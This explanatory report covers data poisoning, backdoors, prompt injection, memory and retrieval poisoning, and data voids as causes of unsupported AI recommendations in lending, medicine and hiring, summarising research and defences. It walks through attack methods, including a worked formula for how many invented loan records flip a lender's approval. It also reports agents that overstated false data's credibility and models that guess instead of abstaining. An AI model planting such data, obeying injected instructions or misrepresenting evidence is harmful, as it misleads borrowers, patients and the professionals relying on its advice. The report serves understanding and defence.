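# Poisoned and incomplete data as a cause of unsupported AI recommendations in finance, law, health and employment

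## What makes an AI recommendation unsupported?

A decision-support system is software that gives a person or organisation a score, ranking, diagnosis or proposed action for a decision about someone. Banks use such systems when they lend, hospitals when they choose a treatment, and employers when they sift applications. Some are statistical models that turn a row of figures into a number, such as an applicant's probability of default. Others contain a large language model (LLM), which has learned from large amounts of text and produces answers in ordinary language. A single product can combine both kinds. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls the first kind predictive AI and the second generative AI.

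AI systems in finance, law, health and employment all depend on data, and most return an answer whether the data are good or bad. A recommendation is unsupported if the true and relevant data available to the system do not justify it, even if it turns out to be right.

### Three tests of support

A recommendation resembles the conclusion of an argument, with the data as its premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* explains that many philosophers who study everyday reasoning follow Johnson and Blair in requiring premises to be acceptable, relevant and sufficient. A premise is acceptable if it is true or reasonable in some other way, and relevant if it gives the conclusion any support. Premises are sufficient if they give enough support to warrant accepting the conclusion. Applied to a decision-support system, this standard requires the data to be true, to bear on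 the case at hand and to be sufficient for the recommendation.

Suppose a self-employed carpenter asks a bank for a loan to buy a van. A forged bank statement in his file is false evidence. Repayment records of salaried office workers may be accurate but only weakly relevant to someone whose income depends on the building season. One genuine invoice from a good month is true and relevant, but far too little to lend on. To judge a recommendation to lend, a reviewer would discard whatever is false or irrelevant and ask whether the remaining evidence justifies the loan. A recommendation can therefore be supported even if one item is false. If three years of genuine accounts are enough by themselves, a dealer's inflated valuation of the carpenter's tools makes no difference.

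Sufficiency is usually the hardest criterion to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "conductive" arguments, in which several reasons, none decisive alone, together justify the conclusion, and "defeasible" arguments, whose conclusion a further fact can overturn. A credit recommendation is both. Steady income, a clean repayment history and a modest loan together make a case for lending, but one undisclosed debt can undo it. Much also depends on unstated premises. When software treats an empty field for "other debts" as zero, the recommendation rests on the assumption that an unrecorded debt does not exist, and that assumption needs testing as much as any figure in the file. Blair returned to the criteria some thirty years later in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, acknowledging criticisms of each but keeping them in "much-modified roles". They work better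 as questions to ask about a recommendation than as a formula for determining its quality.

The EU's AI Act uses similar terms. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires high-risk systems to use training, validation and testing data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. This standard applies to data sets, but whether a recommendation is supported depends on the individual case. A bank could train its model on data that satisfy Article 10 and still refuse the carpenter because of another man's credit file.

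The outcome of a recommendation does not establish whether it was supported. Suppose the bank lends on a forged statement that triples the carpenter's income, and he repays every instalment because an aunt has left him money. The recommendation was unsupported and turned out right by luck. If every record had instead been genuine, complete and relevant, but a month later he had fallen from a roof, been unable to work and defaulted, the recommendation would have been supported but wrong. A bank that judges its system by repayment alone will count the loan on the forged statement as a success and have no reason to look more closely at the next one.

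### One loan application, from data to decision

The bank in this example uses a statistical model to calculate the probability of default and an LLM-based assistant to collect documents, write up the case and propose a decision. Years before the carpenter applies, the bank starts gathering records of past loans to train the model. It labels each record with the outcome the model should learn to predict, "repaid" or "defaulted". *Recital 67* of the AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, expressly includes labels in its data quality criteria. A training procedure then uses the labelled records to set the model's parameters, the internal numbers that turn an application into a score.

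Everything after that belongs to what Vassilev and colleagues call the deployment stage, in which a finished model works on new cases. When the carpenter applies, the software looks up documents or records, such as his credit file and bank statements, and gives them to the model to use in its answer. This step is called retrieval. The carpenter or a clerk types in further facts. The assistant may also draw on stored memory, which holds facts and preferences between conversations, such as that this loan officer wants business accounts ahead of personal ones. The resulting recommendation consists of a default probability of 4.1 per cent and a paragraph in favour of the loan. A loan officer reviews it, and the bank decides.

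False or absent data can enter at any of these points.

| Step | How data can be false | How data can be absent |
|---|---|---|
| Training records and labels | A broker bribes an employee to relabel his clients' defaults as repaid | The bank has no repayment outcome for anyone it refused |
| Model | Someone at the supplier alters the parameters before delivery | The designers provided no input for seasonal income |
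| Retrieved records | Someone slips a forged statement into the document store | The credit bureau's file omits another loan |
| Facts typed in | The carpenter overstates his turnover | He leaves "other debts" empty |
| Stored memory | A web page plants an entry that names one valuation firm as reliable | The assistant never saved an officer's note that the carpenter shares his name with a bankrupt |
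| Recommendation | Someone with access to the software changes the score on its way to the screen | The screen omits a warning that a lookup failed |
| Reviewer | An accomplice confirms the false turnover by telephone | The officer sees the score without the documents |
| Decision | The officer enters a false reason for a refusal | The bank keeps no reason at all |

Some of these faults are harder to see than others. The missing outcomes of refused applicants are an example of selective labels, where outcomes are known only for people who received a particular decision. The bank can't recover these outcomes from its existing records because the loans were never made. If someone has tampered with the model's parameters, the bank can inspect every record it holds and find nothing wrong. Vassilev and colleagues class this as model poisoning, separate from data poisoning.

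Faults also pass from one step to the next. If the officer checks the assistant's paragraph against a summary that the assistant drew from the same forged statement, the two will match and the check won't expose the forgery. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite evidence against it or to miss what the system did not flag, weakens the check further. The decision may then become a training record for the bank's next model. The AI Act addresses this loop by requiring developers to examine their data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

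### Poisoning, error, missing data, injection and invention

Data poisoning means deliberately adding, changing or removing data so that a system that learns from or consults that data gives the result the attacker wants. The broker's relabelled defaults are an example. Intent is part of the meaning, and the survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an adversary who intentionally manipulates training data. Vassilev and colleagues restrict the term to attacks on training data, which would leave out a forged statement among the retrieved records. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that some researchers use "poisoning" only for altered training data, while others include changes to the training process itself. A definition that includes consulted data suits systems that go on consulting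 data after training, because false documents can mislead them too.

The definition also covers removing data, which Fendley and colleagues call an understudied form of attack. If someone deletes one neighbourhood's repaid loans from the training records, the deletion creates no false entries, and the bank may be unable to tell from the remaining records whether the gap is deliberate or accidental.

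An honest error can do the same damage as deliberate poisoning. If a clerk drops a zero from the carpenter's monthly income of 4,000 euros, the model scores him as if he earned 400. Missing data are a different problem, since every record in the file may be correct. If another lender does not report its loans to the credit bureau, the carpenter's file cannot support a conclusion about his total debt.

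Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads that the model treats as an instruction. It exploits the way an LLM application typically joins the designer's instructions and outside material into a single input. For example, a reference letter could contain a line, invisible to a human reader, that directs the assistant to recommend approval. Every factual statement in the letter may still be true. Prompt injection overlaps with data poisoning when the command makes the assistant store a false entry that continues to influence later answers, an attack known as memory poisoning.

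OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements that language models generate. They can occur without an attacker or a faulty record. For example, the carpenter's accounts show that he opened his business in 2019, but the assistant writes 2014. The recommendation to lend is unsupported if it depends on those five imaginary years of trading. If the genuine accounts justify the loan, the recommendation is still supported, although its explanation contains a false statement.

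*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual training objective would produce errors even if the training text contained none. The risk is greatest for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that follow no pattern and appear rarely or never in the training data. To that extent hallucination and missing data overlap, because the model guesses when it lacks the information.

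Some marketing is close to the borderline of data poisoning. A manufacturer that publishes an honest description of its product also hopes that AI systems will use it, and few people would call that poisoning. A marketer who posts praise across the web under hundreds of invented names is poisoning the data, even if a real customer might have written each compliment, because the posts misrepresent how many people independently hold that opinion. A thousand copies of one opinion support a recommendation no better than a single copy does, but a system that treats repetition as agreement will count them as ample evidence.

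Microsoft (2026) reported a more direct method, in which companies hid instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. When a user clicked the button, the instructions were meant to make the user's own assistant remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were real businesses, and Microsoft compared the practice to manipulating search rankings and to adware, software that pushes advertising at people who never knowingly agreed to it. Microsoft observed attempts, whose success varied between assistants and over time. These attempts still count as poisoning because the user sees an offer to summarise a page and does not know that accepting it may also change later advice.

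Intent matters a good deal to anyone trying to prevent these failures. Clerks drop zeros without regard to the bank's controls, so a random sample of files gives a fair idea of how often it happens. An attacker looks for places the sample does not reach, and changes method when the bank improves its checks. Vassilev and colleagues therefore warn that many existing defences may prove vulnerable as attackers' techniques evolve. Intent also matters to blame, because a broker who bribes an employee has done something different from a tired clerk, and the bank's responsibility for failing to notice may also differ. Intent matters very little to the carpenter, who has no van whether a rival altered his record or a clerk mistyped it. In both cases he needs someone to find the false entry, correct it and decide again.

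### Why the answer looks the same either way

The calculation gives the carpenter's score of 4.1 per cent its decimal place, whatever the quality of the data. If a field is empty, the software may fill it with zero or the average of other applicants and still produce an equally exact figure. A score based on seven facts, four averages and a forgery therefore looks the same to the officer as one based on twelve verified facts, unless the designers chose to display what went into each score.

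An LLM's fluent prose can also mislead readers. A human writer who knows little about a case often hesitates or turns vague, which readers have learned to treat as a warning. An LLM's fluency comes from the language it has learned, so it can write as smoothly about an empty file as about a full one. Microsoft notes that users may accept a confident answer at face value, and those who suspect tampering may not know how to check for it. It advises users to inspect the assistant's stored memories and ask for reasons and references. This can help, but an assistant that has stored a false source as trustworthy may well cite it.

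A system could instead abstain, meaning that it declines to recommend or asks for more information when its data are insufficient. Kalai and colleagues argue that LLMs often fail to abstain partly because of how developers grade them. Most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. A model that always admits its uncertainty therefore ranks below an otherwise similar model that always guesses.

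## How does poisoned training data change what a model recommends?

Training records influence a model directly, because training adjusts the model to fit them, whereas test scores influence it indirectly, through what its developers choose to reward. The bank's credit model starts with arbitrary parameters and calculates a default probability for each past borrower. The training procedure compares that probability with the borrower's label, "repaid" or "defaulted", and measures the mismatch as a number called the loss. It then repeatedly adjusts the parameters by small amounts to reduce the total loss. The trained model gives applicants a low default probability if they resemble past borrowers labelled "repaid" and a high one if they resemble those labelled "defaulted".

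An LLM learns from text in much the same way. It reads the beginning of a passage and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The first and largest round, pre-training, draws heavily on the public web. Developers usually follow it with fine-tuning, further training on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers to medical questions.

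Neither procedure checks whether an example is true. An invented loan labelled "repaid" lowers the predicted default probability of similar applicants just as a real one would. Someone who can add records to the training data can therefore change the model when the developer trains it, without touching its software.

### General damage, targeted errors and backdoors

A classification published by NIST, the US standards institute (Vassilev et al., 2025), sorts poisoning by what the attacker wants. An availability attack makes the model worse at everything, until its owner can no longer rely on it. The simplest method is label flipping, such as swapping "repaid" and "defaulted" in loan records, though ruining a model this way may take a large percentage of false records. In an early experiment, researchers trained a spam filter on "spam" that contained long runs of words from legitimate email,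 and the filter began to block legitimate messages. Because the damage affects every kind of case, developers can usually detect it with ordinary accuracy measures.

Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers for a few chosen cases and leaves its other answers unchanged. A subpopulation attack does the same for a whole group, such as every applicant in one trade and district. NIST calls targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cites a proof by Jagielski and colleagues that defence against subpopulation attacks has inherent limits.

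A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature or phrase, called the trigger. Gu and colleagues demonstrated the first one in 2017 by adding a small patch to some training images and changing their labels. The resulting classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to any image with the patch. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for facial recognition. In the bank's case, the trigger might be the name of one valuation firm, and the model would give a low default probability to any application that mentioned the firm. The bank's tests would miss the backdoor unless a test application named the same firm.

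In clean-label poisoning, an attacker can supply training examples but can't control their labels. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file but antivirus software decides whether to label it malicious. In lending, a broker with no access to the bank's records could have associates take out small loans and repay them promptly. Every label would be correct, but the loans would misrepresent how the broker's ordinary clients behave.

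### The attacker's problem, and forty invented loans

An attacker has to choose false records before the developer trains on them, so the best choice depends on the outcome of a later training run. Mathematically, this is one optimisation nested inside another. Let D be the genuine records, P the records the attacker adds, and w any candidate setting of the model's parameters. The developer solves the inner problem:

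θ(P) = argmin over w of Σ ℓ(f(x; w), y), summed over all (x, y) in D ∪ P

Here f(x; w) is the model's output for a record x, y is the label, and ℓ is the loss on that record. In words, the developer finds the parameters θ(P) that best fit the genuine and false records together. The attacker solves the outer problem:

P̂ = argmax over P of G(θ(P)), subject to |P| ≤ m

The attacker looks for the set of at most m false records that produces the largest gain G after training. For an availability attack, G is the model's average error. For a targeted attack, it is the probability that the model gives the attacker's desired answer on the chosen cases, and for a backdoor, it is the probability of that answer on inputs that contain the trigger. An attacker who wants to stay hidden also requires that accuracy on all other cases hardly change.

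Working out which false records to add is hard when the target is a large neural network, because in principle each candidate set needs its own training run. The attacker may also need full knowledge of the model and its data. NIST describes a common workaround, in which the attacker designs the records against a substitute model and hopes they also work on the real one.

Simple models are far easier to attack. Suppose a lender sorts applicants into groups and approves any group whose past default rate is below 8 per cent. Training this model only means dividing each group's defaults by its number of loans. One small group has 20 genuine loans, of which 4 ended in default, so its rate is 20 per cent and the lender refuses it. A broker with access to the records adds 40 invented loans, all repaid. The group now shows 4 defaults in 60 loans, or 6.7 per cent, and the lender approves it. The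 people in the group are no better able to repay, so about one in five of the loans the lender then makes to them will default.

The broker can work out how many invented loans he needs without knowing anything about machine learning. If a group has d defaults among n genuine loans and the threshold is t, he needs enough invented loans, m, that d / (n + m) < t, which gives m > d/t − n. For this group that is 4/0.08 − 20 = 30, so thirty-one would have been enough. The size of the whole data set does not affect the result. If the group had 2,000 genuine loans with the same default rate, the broker would need more than 3,000 invented ones. Groups with few genuine records are therefore the easiest to attack.

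If the lender holds 100,000 records, the forty invented ones make up 0.04 per cent of them and the group's twenty genuine loans make up 0.02 per cent. Even if the lender's predictions for all twenty genuine loans changed from right to wrong, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.02 percentage points. A lender that checks it to one decimal place would be unlikely to notice the drop.

Real credit models don't treat each group separately, so records of similar applicants in other groups also influence the score and might partly offset or amplify the effect of the forty records. The basic pattern still appears in experiments on tables of records and on text, where subpopulation attacks needed few false examples relative to the size of the group.

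### Medical misinformation in pre-training data

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the same weakness in LLMs that give medical information. They simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text. Most of its mentions of medical concepts come from PubMed's collections of biomedical research, but a significant number come from Common Crawl, a store of web pages, many of unverified origin. NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, explains that an attacker could hide false articles in a website's invisible code when web crawlers were due to collect it. The researchers skipped that step and mixed the articles into the training text themselves.

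The researchers used GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial LLM from OpenAI, to write 50,000 false medical articles averaging 600 tokens each. They then trained their own LLMs from scratch. One clean model and six poisoned ones had 1.3 billion parameters, and false articles made up 0.5 or 1 per cent of the poisoned models' training text. Larger models had 4 billion parameters and trained on 104.7 billion tokens, of which as little as 0.001 per cent was false text. To measure harm, the researchers gave the models short openings about the treatment, risks or symptoms of a condition, let them complete the text, and read hundreds of the results.

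Replacing as little as 0.001 per cent of the training tokens significantly increased harmful answers from the 4-billion-parameter model. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), who review the experiment in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, put the increase at 4.8 per cent, without specifying whether they mean percentage points or a relative rise. On either reading, the poisoned model gave harmful answers somewhat more often than a clean model, which is harder to spot in use than a consistent error.

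Alber and colleagues report in their supplement that all 50,000 articles cost less than $100. A dose of 0.001 per cent of 104.7 billion tokens is about 1.05 million tokens, or some 1,750 articles. At that rate, they would cost less than $4 to write, excluding the cost of getting them into a real developer's training data.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the public tests that developers commonly use for medical LLMs, including questions from medical licensing and entrance exams. The lending example suggests that this happened because such tests cover medicine broadly, so few questions would have involved the limited set of concepts in the false articles.

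The researchers also tried to repair the models by starting each prompt with an instruction to follow evidence-based medicine, supplying relevant PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuning one model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these measures significantly reduced harmful output. But the models had never been trained to follow instructions or make good use of supplied documents, and the researchers acknowledge that results might differ for models that had been. The finding is therefore weak evidence of how well the same measures would work in a commercial assistant.

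NYU Langone wrote that the research team injected misinformation into "the most popular LLMs, such as GPT-4 and LlaMA 2". The supplement describes only models that the team trained for the experiment, so the results are not evidence that anyone has poisoned GPT-4 or LlaMA 2.

### A screen that catches 91.9 per cent of harmful content

Alber and colleagues had more success checking the model's answers than repairing the model. Their screen uses a knowledge graph, a database in which each entry links two concepts by a relationship, such as a drug that "may treat" a disease. GPT-4 first breaks an answer into statements of this form. The screen then looks up each statement in a graph of 416,302 relationships and counts it as false if it finds no match. A separate step handles negation, because early versions confused "does not treat" with "treats".

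The screen caught 91.9 per cent of harmful passages and had an F1 score of 85.7 per cent. The first figure is its recall, R, the share of harmful passages that it flagged. F1 combines recall with precision, P, the share of flagged passages that really were harmful, according to the formula F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Solving for precision gives:

P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = 0.857 × 0.919 / (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 0.80

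About one flag in five was therefore a false alarm, which matches the precision of 80.3 per cent reported in the supplement. The screen's overall accuracy, also given there, was 78.1 per cent.

Those figures imply a more serious limitation, which is that the screen flagged more than half of the harmless passages in the test. Let h be the share of test passages that were harmful. The screen missed 0.081h and raised false alarms on about 0.225h, and together these must equal the 21.9 per cent of passages that it judged wrongly. Harmful passages therefore made up about 71 per cent of the test, and the screen must have flagged about 56 per cent of the harmless ones. If a hospital's LLM gave 1,000 answers of which ten were harmful, a screen with the same error rates would catch nine of the ten and also flag roughly 560 harmless answers. Part of the difficulty is that the screen cannot distinguish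 a false statement from a true one that is missing from the graph.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

Alber and colleagues measured the amount of poisoned text as a share of the training text. If that share determines whether poisoning works, a model trained on ten times as much text needs ten times as many false documents, and the largest models are the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, using 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each model from scratch, generally giving larger models proportionally more text, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

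The planted backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase but write normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict and so rises sharply when a model starts to output random tokens. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size exceeded 200 by the end of training, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. An attacker needed about the same number of documents at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

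In further experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data. In one, the trigger made an existing model switch from English to German. In another, the researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples required changed little when the clean fine-tuning data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

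None of this shows that 250 documents can make a model give subtly wrong medical or financial advice. A trigger phrase rarely occurs in clean text, so nothing else in the training data contradicts what the model learns about it from the poisoned documents, but thousands of accurate pages would contradict a false claim about a common vaccine. The lending example suggests that the number of false documents needed would then depend on how much genuine material covers the topic, which would make rare diseases and obscure drugs easier targets. This is an inference, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data. Gibberish is also easy to notice. A loan officer would discard it, but would accept a plausible recommendation to lend.

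### Poisoned fine-tuning in medicine

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examines plausible but harmful advice. The researchers took de-identified hospital notes from a research database and generated both normal and harmful answers to them. The harmful answers discouraged vaccination, proposed dangerous drug combinations or ordered unnecessary scans. The researchers then fine-tuned several LLMs on either the normal or the harmful answers and compared the models' recommendations on patient notes.

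| Recommendation | GPT-4o, clean | GPT-4o, poisoned | Llama-3.3 70B, clean | Llama-3.3 70B, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 99.5% | 20.4% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| Ultrasound | 49.5% | 97.0% | 36.3% | 100% |
| CT scan | 75.0% | 92.0% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| X-ray | 71.5% | 98.0% | 87.6% | 100% |
| MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

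Scan recommendations increased less, partly because the clean models already recommended many scans. The poisoned models behaved similarly on patient summaries from a second source, so the effect wasn't specific to one hospital's notes. Llama-3.3 70B was more susceptible to poisoning than the older Llama-2 models.

General medical tests again did little to reveal the poisoning. On three sets of medical questions, most of the poisoned GPT-4o models' scores were within about three percentage points of their clean counterparts' scores, and the model that ordered unnecessary scans did slightly better on all three. Two drops were larger than the reported sampling error would readily explain. The model that proposed dangerous drug combinations scored 61.2 per cent on one set, compared with 67.7 per cent for its clean counterpart, and the model that discouraged vaccination scored 69.9 per cent on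 another, compared with 73.6 per cent. A hospital would need a clean version of the same model to notice either drop. Yang and colleagues also found that poisoned fine-tuning left some of the adjusted parameters unusually large, which might help to detect it. Shrinking these parameters reduced the X-ray attack's success rate from 100 to 72 per cent but had less effect on other tasks.

The attack required much more control than a few hundred web pages would provide. As the researchers raised the poisoned share of the fine-tuning set, harmful recommendations increased. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect did not level off until about 75 per cent of the set was poisoned. Clean and poisoned examples gave opposite answers to the same kind of question, so this result fits the explanation for Souly and colleagues' low numbers. Someone who can replace most of a hospital's fine-tuning data is probably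 an insider, a contractor or the supplier of the data.

### Could an attacker do this to a system in use?

Size alone is unlikely to protect a model. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed did not increase with model size, up to 13 billion parameters, and Yang and colleagues used fine-tuning to change the advice of much larger models. But it is extrapolation to apply the 250-document result to the biggest commercial models, which are trained from scratch on far more text.

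The effect of later training is a larger uncertainty. Commercial LLMs go through several more rounds of training after pre-training, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic versions of those rounds. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, and they describe earlier findings on persistence as inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors that make a model produce gibberish survived fine-tuning, but they tested only models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones had trained on less text than is usual for their size. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors were more persistent in larger models, but they had not planted them during pre-training.

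The attacks require very different levels of access. Almost anyone can publish a web page, and NIST notes that an attacker may be able to buy expired web domains that a published training set still lists as sources, then replace their content. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues (2023) that an attacker might manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text. Changing a bank's loan records requires an insider or a compromised account. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how researchers inserted false biomedical facts into a model by altering 1.1 per cent of its parameters, without changing its training data. This method requires access to the model itself, and would suit someone who distributes altered copies of a free model.

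False data is easiest to plant on the web, but attackers probably have less motive to do it there because they have the least control over the result. Someone who publishes false articles across the web cannot know which developers will collect them, whether a data filter will remove them or what will remain after fine-tuning, and may wait months to find out. A broker who alters his own clients' records knows which lender will use them and earns a commission on every loan.

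Poisoning has also happened outside laboratories. NIST considers it difficult to carry out in the real world but lists three documented targets. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot in 2016 after users poisoned it in less than a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through. Others submitted altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, causing it to misclassify that ransomware family. All three systems kept learning from new data after release. None made decisions about loans, treatment, legal claims or jobs, but a lender that regularly retrains its model on recent loans is open to similar attacks. A broker could add a few records, wait for the next version and check whether more of his clients were approved.

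An attacker can often get the same result without changing the training data. Yang and colleagues also gave malicious instructions to unmodified models, and GPT-4o's rate of recommending vaccination fell from 88 to 6 per cent. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, instructions hidden in retrieved material are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data for medical tools that look up documents or act on a user's behalf.

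## How do false documents and planted memories mislead a model already in use?

In retrieval poisoning, an attacker plants a false document where a model will look it up. The attacker doesn't have to wait for a training run, because the document can change the next answer without changing the model's parameters. Whether the attack succeeds depends on how the system picks the few passages that its LLM reads.

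### How retrieval selects passages

Before anyone asks a question, the software cuts its collection of documents into passages, often of a few hundred words each. An embedding model, a program trained to compare texts by meaning, turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. "The borrower missed three payments" and "the client fell into arrears" get similar vectors, although they share hardly any words. When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too. The software then scores the passages against the question, commonly by cosine similarity:

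s(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Here q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. The product q · p is found by multiplying the vectors number by number and adding the results, and |q| and |p| are the vectors' lengths. With only two numbers per vector, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while a passage at (4, −3) scores 0. The software puts the k highest-scoring passages, often five or ten, into the LLM's input with the question, and the rest have no effect. The LLM writes its answer from that input and from what it learned in training.

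The score measures closeness of subject, so a forged passage can score as well as a genuine one. To mislead the model, a planted passage must rank among the top k and then sway the answer. It must do both because text that only repeated the question would rank high without changing the answer, while a persuasive essay that never mentioned the subject would not be retrieved. *PoisonedRAG*, a paper by Zou and colleagues first circulated in 2024, was an early statement of these two conditions. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved passages.) In its experiments, adding five false passages per question to a collection of millions produced the attacker's chosen answer about 90 per cent of the time. The LLMs tested are now several generations old, so that figure is out of date.

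A manipulated financial news story has to meet both conditions. Hidden text in a job application meets the first automatically because the employer's system has to read the application.

### Five planted passages among a million

Suppose the bank's assistant searches a million passages of trade news, court reports and customer reviews, and reads the five best matches. The loan officer asks whether the firm that valued the carpenter's tools is reliable. The firm's owner has planted five passages that praise it.

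| Rank | Passage | Similarity | Does the model read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted review | 0.93 | Yes |
| 2 | Planted trade article | 0.91 | Yes |
| 3 | Planted review | 0.90 | Yes |
| 4 | Genuine court report on inflated valuations | 0.88 | Yes |
| 5 | Planted customer letter | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | Genuine complaint | 0.84 | No |
| 7 | Genuine trade article | 0.82 | No |
| 8 | Planted directory entry | 0.79 | No |

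The planted passages make up 0.0005 per cent of the collection but 80 per cent (four out of five) of the passages the model receives. A careful model might still give the one court report more weight than the four planted compliments. But it can't take the complaint ranked sixth into account, because it receives only the top five passages.

If an attacker plants m passages and the model reads k, the planted share of the evidence is at most min(m, k) / k, regardless of the collection's size. Reading more passages helps, since five planted passages can make up at most a quarter of twenty. But it helps only if the collection holds enough genuine material about the firm. Otherwise the extra passages will be about other firms, and the planted ones will still be most of the relevant evidence. As with the small groups of loans in a training set, subjects with few genuine records are the easiest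 to poison.

### Altered data sets and research agents

*PoisonedRAG* assumed that the attacker knew which collection the system would search. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, dropped that assumption and tested AI agents, which are LLMs that run searches, download files and write code to analyse them. In the attack they studied, an attacker copies a genuine data set, alters the copy, adds a misleading description and uploads it to an open platform. An honest researcher then asks an agent a question on the subject without mentioning any data set, and the agent may find the altered copy.

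The experiment covered five topics, including hiring discrimination, traffic stops in Philadelphia and the safety of autonomous vehicles. For hiring, the genuine table listed studies up to 2021 and showed little recent change in the callback gap, the difference in how often employers respond to majority and minority applicants. The researchers added rows from invented later studies, which made the gap widen in one false version and narrow in another. One author altered the data, and another wrote the research questions independently. The researchers kept the false data off the public internet by using private repositories that looked public to the agents.

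Gyevnár and colleagues tested three agents on five topics, with two false versions of each data set, three wordings of each question and five repetitions, for a total of 450 runs. They counted a run as a full success for the false data if it reached the agent's results and the agent raised neither a caveat nor a suspicion. This happened in 49.6 per cent of runs. In another 9.8 per cent, the false data reached the results but the agent expressed some reservation.

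| Agent | Full success of the attack | Agent flagged the data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.3% | 4.7% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 31.3% | 11.3% |

Few of the attacks failed because an agent spotted the tampering, although Codex looks twice as resistant as Gemini CLI. The attack failed completely in 183 runs. The reported percentages imply that the agent never downloaded the false data in 71 of these runs and identified deliberate manipulation in only four. In the remaining 108, the agent had the file but its false figures never reached the results. Sometimes the agent set the data aside because they had not been peer-reviewed. More often it judged them too weak statistically or unsuited to the method the question called for. Agents flagged a problem in 27 of all 450 runs, and in 23 of those they attributed it to an honest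 error.

More demanding questions led to fewer false conclusions, but the rate at which agents detected the forgery showed no reliable trend across the three wordings. With a neutral one-sentence question, 61.3 per cent of runs ended in a false conclusion, compared with 26.7 per cent for a long question that asked for critical analysis. Gyevnár and colleagues attribute much of this drop to agents that never retrieved the file, as the download rate fell from 90.7 to 76.7 per cent, but their figures suggest that downloads played a smaller role. Among runs that did download the file, the share with a false conclusion also fell, from about 68 to 35 per cent. If that share had stayed at 68 per cent, fewer downloads would have reduced false conclusions only to about 52 per cent of all runs. Most of the drop therefore came after the download, when agents left the data out for reasons unrelated to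 forgery.

This resistance is partly luck. Some agents missed the false data because they searched for a single broad word and got too many results, while others used so many keywords that the file did not match. An attacker who pushed the file up the search results would make some of these agents more likely to find it. Three of the four platforms count an owner's own downloads, so an owner can easily inflate a file's popularity.

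Some agents also made the false data seem more credible than the attacker had. One described an altered data set as pre-registered, meaning that its creators had published their plan before collecting the data, although its description contained no such claim. Another claimed that a peer-reviewed article cited the altered version, when the article cited the genuine one. In some runs the agent found both versions but questioned the genuine one, repeating criticisms from the false description.

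Experts disagree or the evidence is still thin on all five topics, so these rates may not carry over to settled questions in medicine or science. The researchers also built a search tool and told the agents to begin with it, though in spot checks without that instruction the agents still looked for data sets. An LLM scored the runs, and its scores agreed well with those of a human who scored a tenth of them. Telling the agents to audit where data came from reduced the attack's full successes to zero, but nobody has tested that check against an attacker who expects it. Gyevnár and colleagues say the attack has not been observed in real use.

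### A disease with no genuine literature

In those experiments, the false data competed with genuine data. A data void is a subject on which a search finds little or nothing genuine, and *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) describes ways to exploit one. Attackers can coin a term, publish its only definition and get people to use the term in their questions. They can also attach an invented detail to a real event, such as the claim that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red. People who have heard the claim then ask about it, and the planted pages may be the only ones that address it. The researchers dropped one test case, an invented medical regimen, because it could have harmed someone who found it outside the study.

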